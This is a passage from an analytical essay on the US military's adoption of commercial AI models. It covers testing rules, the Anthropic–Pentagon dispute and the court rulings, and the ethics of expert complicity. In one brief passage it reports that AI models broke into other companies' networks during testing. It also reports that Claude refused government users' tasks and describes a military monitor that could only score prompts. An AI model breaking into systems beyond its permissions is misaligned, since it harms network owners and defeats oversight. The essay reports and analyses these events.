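One of their examples is the safety case, which is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators often base their approval on one. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as they quote it, refers to a target "set based on a safety case". That reverses the usual order, in which society sets the threshold and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Another proposed kind of safety case would show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or specifying a tolerable probability.

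The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI it usually means prompting a model to produce harmful output and then adjusting the model. This can find real problems, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in any particular use.

In the last step of the argument, a military official who manages risk sees these familiar terms, assumes that the system has met the usual standards, and approves it. The companies' language would then legitimise a use that nobody had tested.

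The change in vocabulary is well documented, because anyone can compare the companies' published frameworks with older engineering standards. There is also some evidence that the Pentagon adopted the companies' approach. It set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force looked at general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods. It ended with the creation of a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and little is public about that office's testing methods.

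The claim that this vocabulary misled officials into approving unsafe systems is an inference. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an official who made that mistake, and one of their own examples is evidence against the claim. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

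They also cite press reports from Gaza. The Israeli military used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. It also used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones. These are serious examples of an army using poorly tested software, but they don't show that anyone relied on an AI company's safety claims when deciding to use it.

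Some of the officials most enthusiastic about military AI do not seem to want reassurance about safety. In a February 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West blame the AI industry for making the word "safety" so vague that a politician can mock it while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. They may be right, but the speech also suggests that the administration would have pushed ahead whatever the companies called their tests.

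Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in ways that people do not. For instance, every copy of a model may make the same mistake, while a hundred linguists will make different ones. But a commander who is short of linguists has to choose between a model, an exhausted translator and no translation. A fixed threshold could rule out a model that would have led to fewer errors.

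Even with better testing, safety work could still make harmful military uses more acceptable. If a company proved that its model failed less than once in 1,000 uses, the military would have a good reason to use it more. Engineers normally take a system's purpose as given, as the laboratory that tested London's facial recognition did, so their tests cannot show whether an army should intercept those calls or attack the people who make them.

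### Risk forecasts, exercises and seminars

The Pentagon also bought safety advice from the companies that were selling it AI models. Under 2025 contracts obtained by The Intercept, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant predicting the dangers their own products might pose. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the military in tabletop exercises, or discussions of how to handle an invented crisis. Google was also to lead several seminars on "responsible AI".

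The contracts justify this arrangement by crediting the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and describing how they could help the department avoid surprises and reduce the risks of future models. An exercise might reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch a system off, which is useful to learn before a war. A seminar might teach an officer to check a model's answer even when it sounds confident. Neither measures how often a model fails at a particular task, but an officer who has attended both may feel that the experts have dealt with the risks.

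Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit their interests, such as an arms race. Research on Tasers gives some reason to take the conflict seriously, since authors affiliated with the manufacturer reached reassuring conclusions much more often than others did.

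She also doubted whether the companies were fit to design guardrails, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. These break-ins are a troubling failure of control, but the public learned of them because the companies reported them.

AI companies may know little about how the military uses their models, even if they know the models themselves best. They have the training data, the records of past failures and the unreleased models, so an outsider could hardly forecast next year's risks without their help. But when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know.

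The contracts could narrow this gap, because they allow the military to give the companies mission briefings and test data for military uses. A company could then test its model on something close to the real task. Someone outside the company would still need to keep separate test data that the company had never seen, since a model can do well on examples its makers have prepared it for.

Defenders of the arrangement can also say that the Pentagon's own testing rules still apply, whatever the companies predict or teach.

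### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known of these rules is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. OpenAI's contract cites the revised version, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement whenever weapons with autonomous functions use force.

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. After the main operational tests, the military must test any further changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features, and must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. On paper, these rules address the main reasons a set of trials without failures can mislead.

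The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must check the test plans or results and confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks.

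The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing. Members of Congress have sought more oversight of this power. A measure summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the department to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Before its 2023 revision, it did not require a "human in the loop" either, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The 2023 text does not contain that phrase. But in June 2026 a Defense Department official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s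 AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official's assurance was stronger than the rule, because a commander might exercise the required judgement when deciding to launch a weapon and leave the choice of targets to the software.

The public directive also gives no failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The military's rules therefore provide for the kind of threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

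The directive's most important gap for AI companies' models is that it covers only weapon systems. It excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. A language model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to an officer may also fall outside it, even if the officer then orders a strike. Other military rules may require testing in such cases, but the directive's senior review would not apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole process that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a similar problem with AI agents that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because they do not clearly fit any of the directive's categories.

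It is hard to know whether the senior review has stopped any weapons. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, Breaking Defense reports. When reporters asked about particular weapons in 2023, a spokesperson said the department could not comment, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders can't tell whether the review discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would need it or whether developers designed weapons to fit the exemptions.

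### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing and gives the defense secretary and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

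The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could improve testing, because the military would know when to retest a model. Suppliers could also find it harder to fix a dangerous fault quickly or to block a use they object to.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own rules in the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes them as emphasising human judgement while urging the department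 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The new directive was due on 3 September. No updated version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to the rules. The department may have issued a revision without announcing it, or missed the deadline.

### Who does the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees the realistic testing the directive requires. The order reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The department said the cut would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services also run their own tests, so the cut did not end military testing, but it left fewer people to check the results independently of those who want the weapon.

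In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's use of AI. Officials said that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The auditors looked at projects including weapons that use AI to recognise targets.

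The auditors also found that the department's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). If so, Google's seminars on responsible AI may have supplied expertise the department lacked, which would make it harder for the department to judge the advice.

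The shortage matters more as targeting speeds up. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI might propose targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon has also cut back its work on protecting civilians. Early in 2025 it moved to close the offices it had set up under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian casualties, including a centre that Congress had required. Their work included helping commanders learn from strikes that had killed civilians. If nobody investigates who died in a strike, the military may record a mistaken target as a success, and any failure rate based on those records would be too low.

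## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, citing its own testing. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The company calls model safety the core of its mission, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. The dispute is therefore a rare test of what happens when a supplier known for safety work refuses a military customer.

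### Claude's early military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, and Claude became the first frontier AI model to run on classified government networks (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). Appeals judges later wrote that the Pentagon had used it in connection with "various military operations" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). From March 2025, the military also had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users.

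Anthropic gave these customers a looser usage policy than it gave the public. By January 2026, the policy let them analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Most of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied largely on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not dispute.

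The two red lines were narrow. The first covered only Americans, and the second would not stop an officer from asking Claude to suggest targets and then ordering the strike himself. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce them. It could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

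Anthropic was therefore less able to detect a breach than OpenAI says it is. But Anthropic's contract prohibited two uses even where the law might allow them, while OpenAI's limits mostly follow the law. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He may have been right, but Anthropic had no comparable layer on Claude Gov.

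### Whether a reputation for safety helped

There is no good public evidence that Anthropic's reputation made officials more comfortable with Claude. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 the government also approved Claude under its cloud security standards. These checks concern whether a supplier can protect secrets, not whether its model is safe to use in a war. Government customers praised Claude's performance. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size as Anthropic's in 2025, so a company evidently did not need Anthropic's reputation to win one.

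Documents from 2024, when agencies first approved Claude, might show that someone relied on Anthropic's safety work, but nobody has published any that do. The evidence that Anthropic's participation affected another company is slightly better. OpenAI claimed more guardrails than Anthropic, using Anthropic's earlier contract as a benchmark of respectability.

### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines.

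From 4 December, Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake could be. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance.

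Michael also complained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as a concession, but the department understandably called this a veto, because an officer under attack could not reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone.

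On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than too dangerous to use.

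Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours.

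Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

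| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Main evidence | Anthropic cannot change or shut down a deployed model | Anthropic builds in restrictions that have stopped government users' tasks |
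| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

The department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's staff said in sworn statements that this was impossible, because the company cannot reach a model once the military has it, and the military tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers did not dispute this. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their remaining argument was that they did not trust the company. According to Lawfare, the government feared that Anthropic would build undisclosed guardrails into its products to reflect its own view of morality.

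Judge Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted that fear. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael went on negotiating after calling the company hostile. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

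Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the D.C. Circuit majority, emphasised that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

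That worry is reasonable in principle, but the best-documented refusals are weak evidence for it because they happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At the argument in May, Rao also called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but that is equally true of the models the Pentagon bought instead.

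The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same dates. The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department acted only when negotiations broke down (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). Judge Lin pointed out that the department acted the day after Amodei publicly criticised its position. Amodei criticised the department and refused its terms in the same statement, so the timing cannot show which of the two it was responding to. The years of tolerated advocacy support the majority's view, but the breadth of the bans supports Lin's, because a department that only wanted a more compliant model would not need to stop its contractors from using Claude in their other business.

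Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the department's action, and she did not reach the First Amendment question. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the action "spectacular overreach" at oral argument. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret the law when Congress's own words described different threats.

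The majority, Katsas and Rao, treated a safeguard, the model's ability to refuse a task, as a liability. By contrast, when the Justice Department's lawyers approved the CIA's interrogations, they counted the doctors' power to stop a session in the programme's favour.

Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

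On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A week later 17 former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, filed a brief in support. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

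### Claude in the Iran war

According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", after Hegseth announced the ban. This did not breach the ban, because Trump and Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the changeover. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the department during that time.

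The reported use does not seem to have crossed Anthropic's red lines either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using AI tools in the conflict and says that people made the final decisions. If that is accurate, Claude could help identify targets for a large bombing campaign without breaking Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare. The company never meant its safeguards to prevent that. In his 26 February statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

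No public evidence shows whether Claude played any part in the strike that killed the Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei's answer that he did not know is believable, since his company could not see the military's prompts. For the same reason, he could not have known whether the military was respecting the red lines.

Anthropic could find out how the military was using Claude only by asking, and asking was risky. During an earlier operation, one of its executives had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling the company a risk. If the military treats such questions as hostile, a supplier that relies on a contract alone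 has almost no way to enforce it.

The war also weakened Anthropic's position in court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

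### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The department needed months to replace Claude. On 10 September, just after the 180 days had run out, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses in its operations, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has reported a serious failure during the move.

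Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to government partners. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the administration's lawyers were defending the designation in court while officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). Anthropic had refused two uses but kept seeking national security work throughout.

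### What the Pentagon objected to

The Pentagon's conduct suggests that it did not regard every safeguard as a defect. The military had worked under the same two bans for about two years, officials kept exchanging drafts, and Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation. Other evidence supports the explanation that the Pentagon did see safeguards as a defect and had no need of a safety-minded company's approval. Hegseth dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism" in his January strategy, and Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department more than the law does.

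It is also hard to tell whether the department could have done without such approval, because it never had to. Claude stayed in use through the phase-out, and OpenAI offered its own list of safeguards within hours. It would have been a better test if every capable supplier with a reputation for safety had refused at the same time.

The evidence fits better with a department that would accept safeguards as long as it decided what they meant. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's bans would have restricted it little, and the dispute was over who had the final say. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public,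 and that a supplier who can withhold or condition a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Katsas and Rao agreed that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the secretary (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

This is a strong argument against giving a company a say in particular operations, but a weaker one against a limit both sides know about before they sign, because the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But the switch took more than six months, and until then the department partly depended on a company it had quarrelled with.

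The department probably treated the two companies so differently in large part because OpenAI accepted the government's reading of the law and did not criticise the department in public. Fear of interruption does not fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's safety stack, if it works as described, could disrupt an operation more easily than a written ban that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

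### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have reduced the military's use of AI. The department had a second supplier the same day and several more by May. Neither the chance of authorisation nor the number of uses in the total-harm formula seems to have fallen, though nobody has published figures that would settle it. Anthropic may even have made the next refusal less effective. Michael now says relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and a department with several suppliers can lose one without much trouble.

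The punishment may also deter other companies. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction of 26 March had already suspended the measures at issue in her case.

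Because of the refusal, the Pentagon had to replace a model in the middle of a war and defend its decision in two courts. The dispute also made public the limits in military AI contracts, which hardly anyone outside the companies and the department had known. The lawsuits revealed the emails, Michael's memorandum and the fact that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, although their employers had taken the work.

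The clearest gain from Anthropic's stand was that OpenAI, a competitor, agreed on 2 March to tighten the surveillance terms in its own contract. Critics could compare OpenAI's original terms with Anthropic's position. OpenAI might have made the change anyway under pressure from its own users and staff, but much of that pressure came from people who supported Anthropic.

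## Whether an expert should take part, object or refuse

Anthropic's refusal did little to reduce the military's use of AI, because other suppliers were ready to replace it. Experts who accept work they dislike often expect that their own refusal would achieve as little. They reason that the activity will happen anyway, that somebody worse would do the job, and that a careful insider can limit the harm. Refusing protects nobody if all three claims are true.

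### Testing the case for taking part

An expert's refusal may prevent an activity if the institution needs the expert to carry it out. North Carolina executed 27 prisoners between 2000 and 2006. In January 2007 the state's medical board said it might discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state then carried out none for years, although it had not declared a moratorium. Lawsuits over other parts of the death penalty may also have kept executions on hold.

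An expert can seldom tell in advance how much the institution needs her. The people recruiting her may say she is easy to replace, but if they keep trying to persuade her, she has some reason to doubt it. When CIA managers heard in 2005 that their doctors might withdraw, they wanted an explanation, which suggests they did not expect the doctors to be easy to replace.

A less careful substitute may also have less authority. Take the hypothetical institution whose safeguards raised total harm from 400 units to 540. Suppose the expert behind those safeguards had refused, and a substitute had cut the harm per use to 6 units instead of 4.

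| Who does the safety work | Chance of approval | Uses | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful expert | 0.9 | 150 | 4 | 540 |
| A substitute with the same authority | 0.9 | 150 | 6 | 810 |
| A substitute with less authority | 0.6 | 120 | 6 | 432 |
| Nobody | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 400 |

If the substitute would have been just as convincing, the expert prevents 270 units of harm by taking part. If the substitute would have been less convincing, she adds 108 units, even though she does the job better. With the other figures in the third row unchanged, taking part and leaving the job to the substitute do equal harm when the substitute brings the chance of approval to 0.75. The expert therefore needs to know how convincing the substitute would be, as well as that somebody else would take the job.

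Whether an insider can limit the harm depends on what her superiors do with her advice. In autumn 2002 the intelligence director at Guantánamo asked the Army psychiatrist Paul Burney and a psychologist to draft an interrogation policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) quotes Burney's recollection that a memo without coercive techniques "wasn't going to go very far". In one evening the two men wrote a list that included stress positions, 20-hour interrogations and exposure to cold until the prisoner shivered. They were uneasy about the list, and added that building rapport worked best and that the techniques might do lasting harm.

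Nine days after the date on the memo that Burney, a psychiatrist, helped write, the commander asked for authority to use 18 techniques. In December Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved all but three, apparently without written guidance on how to use them. The memo's warnings therefore had little effect, while its list of techniques helped the commander make his request. If Burney had refused, somebody else might have written a harsher list, but it would not have come from a psychiatrist.

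### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which every premise of the argument for taking part is true. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man without George's scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

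Utilitarians judge an act by how it affects everyone's welfare, so they would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarians regard this answer as obvious and leave out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". Pomona College's course notes, *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), call the doctrine he attacked negative responsibility, under which George would be to blame for whatever the more zealous chemist did in his place.

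Williams's other objection concerned integrity. Opposition to chemical warfare is one of the commitments that make up George's life, and utilitarians ask him to set it aside whenever doing so would have better consequences overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams tried in much of his work to explain how moral theory could avoid alienating people from their deepest values in this way.

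A utilitarian can reply that George keeps his integrity by leaving other people worse off, since the future victims of the weapons would presumably prefer that the less zealous chemist take the job. Williams considered a similar charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness", and answered that it adds no new fact to the case and is only a way of getting a person to look at his own feelings as a utilitarian would. That is a fair answer to the charge of squeamishness, but it does not address the harm to the victims.

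Williams also considered indirect reasons a utilitarian might have for George to refuse. One is the guilt George would feel, but this would count for little, because by utilitarian standards it is irrational to feel guilty about the best available act. Another is that other people might follow his example where taking part would do more harm. Williams accepted that examples can have such effects, but set them aside here because George "is not in a sufficiently public situation".

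George's case leaves out legitimation, because a new graduate lends a weapons laboratory no respectability. A professional association, or a scientist well known for safety work, could do so by taking part publicly. For them, refusing may have better consequences than taking part even if somebody else does the job. George's case supports a different reason to refuse, which applies even when refusal changes nothing.

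### Lepora and Goodin on complicity

Many experts who take part think they are partly to blame but were still right to do it. The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin defend this view in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that contributing to somebody else's wrongdoing is always wrong in itself, but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Lepora (2017) defines complicity narrowly, as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong that another person commits.

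In the book, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on how bad the wrongdoing is, how far the contributor is responsible for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A summary of their framework, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as:

**Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A doctor freely monitors a practice with a badness of 0.8, contributes 0.5, and does not share its purpose. Her blame is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If she also half shares the purpose, the second term adds 0.5 and her blame rises to 0.9. A bank teller who hands money to an armed robber contributes a great deal, but his responsibility is zero, so his blame is zero. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, and as written the second term adds the same blame for sharing the purpose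 of a petty theft as for sharing the purpose of an atrocity. The formula is still useful because it shows that good intentions do not remove blame. Lepora and Goodin think contributing knowingly is enough for blame.

According to a review of *On Complicity and Compromise* by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin, the size of a contribution depends on how essential and central the act was, how close it was to the wrongdoing, and whether anyone could reverse it. Frequency matters too. The doctor in an interrogation room is close to the harm and contributes often, but the interrogators may not need her. An ethicist who approves the policy may never meet a prisoner, but his contribution may be essential if the institution would not proceed without his approval. That approval may also be hard to reverse. The American Psychological Association took ten years to ban the interrogation work it had approved.

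On this account, an expert who is easy to replace makes a less essential contribution and deserves less blame. Others give replaceability no weight. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, builds on a principle of the philosopher Christopher Kutz and argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are blameworthy whether or not they make a causal difference. On that view, an expert cannot excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have done it. But the argument is only about blame, and she may still want to know which choice would hurt fewer people.

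Lepora and Goodin judge whether complicity is right on balance by comparing its harm with the harm of the person's other options. Experts often compare taking part only with letting someone worse do the job. They could also object from inside, refuse in public, or advise the people affected. If one of these would do as much good, complicity is not necessary to achieve it.

### Doctors at executions

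American doctors face this choice when a state asks them to help with an execution. Lethal injection takes medical skill because staff must place an intravenous line and inject the drugs that kill the prisoner. Human Rights Watch recounts that the American Medical Association's ethics council told doctors in 1980 not to take part, and that the World Medical Association did the same in 1981 but allowed them to certify death.

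The American Medical Association's current rule, set out in *Capital Punishment*, bars doctors from starting the intravenous line or choosing the drugs for an execution. It also bars safety work, such as monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, giving technical advice or inspecting the equipment. Doctors may certify the death once somebody else has declared it. They may also relieve the suffering of a prisoner awaiting execution, for example by giving him a tranquilliser he has asked for. They may decide for themselves whether to support the death penalty.

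Some doctors take part in executions anyway. In *When Law and Ethics Collide*, the surgeon Atul Gawande (2006) asked them why. He found 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse, who together had helped with at least 45, agreed to talk. Gawande found no zealots for the death penalty among them. According to The BMJ, one of the doctors regarded an execution as an end-of-life issue.

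The best argument for doctors taking part in executions is that prisoners suffer when no doctor is present. In the usual method, staff first inject an anaesthetic, then a drug that paralyses the prisoner, then potassium to stop his heart. If the anaesthetic fails, he suffocates and feels intense pain but cannot move. Gawande reports that in six of California's eight most recent executions, logs showed the prisoner was still breathing when he received the paralysing drug, a sign that the anaesthetic may not have worked. A judge therefore ordered the state to have an anaesthetist present to check that the next prisoner was unconscious.

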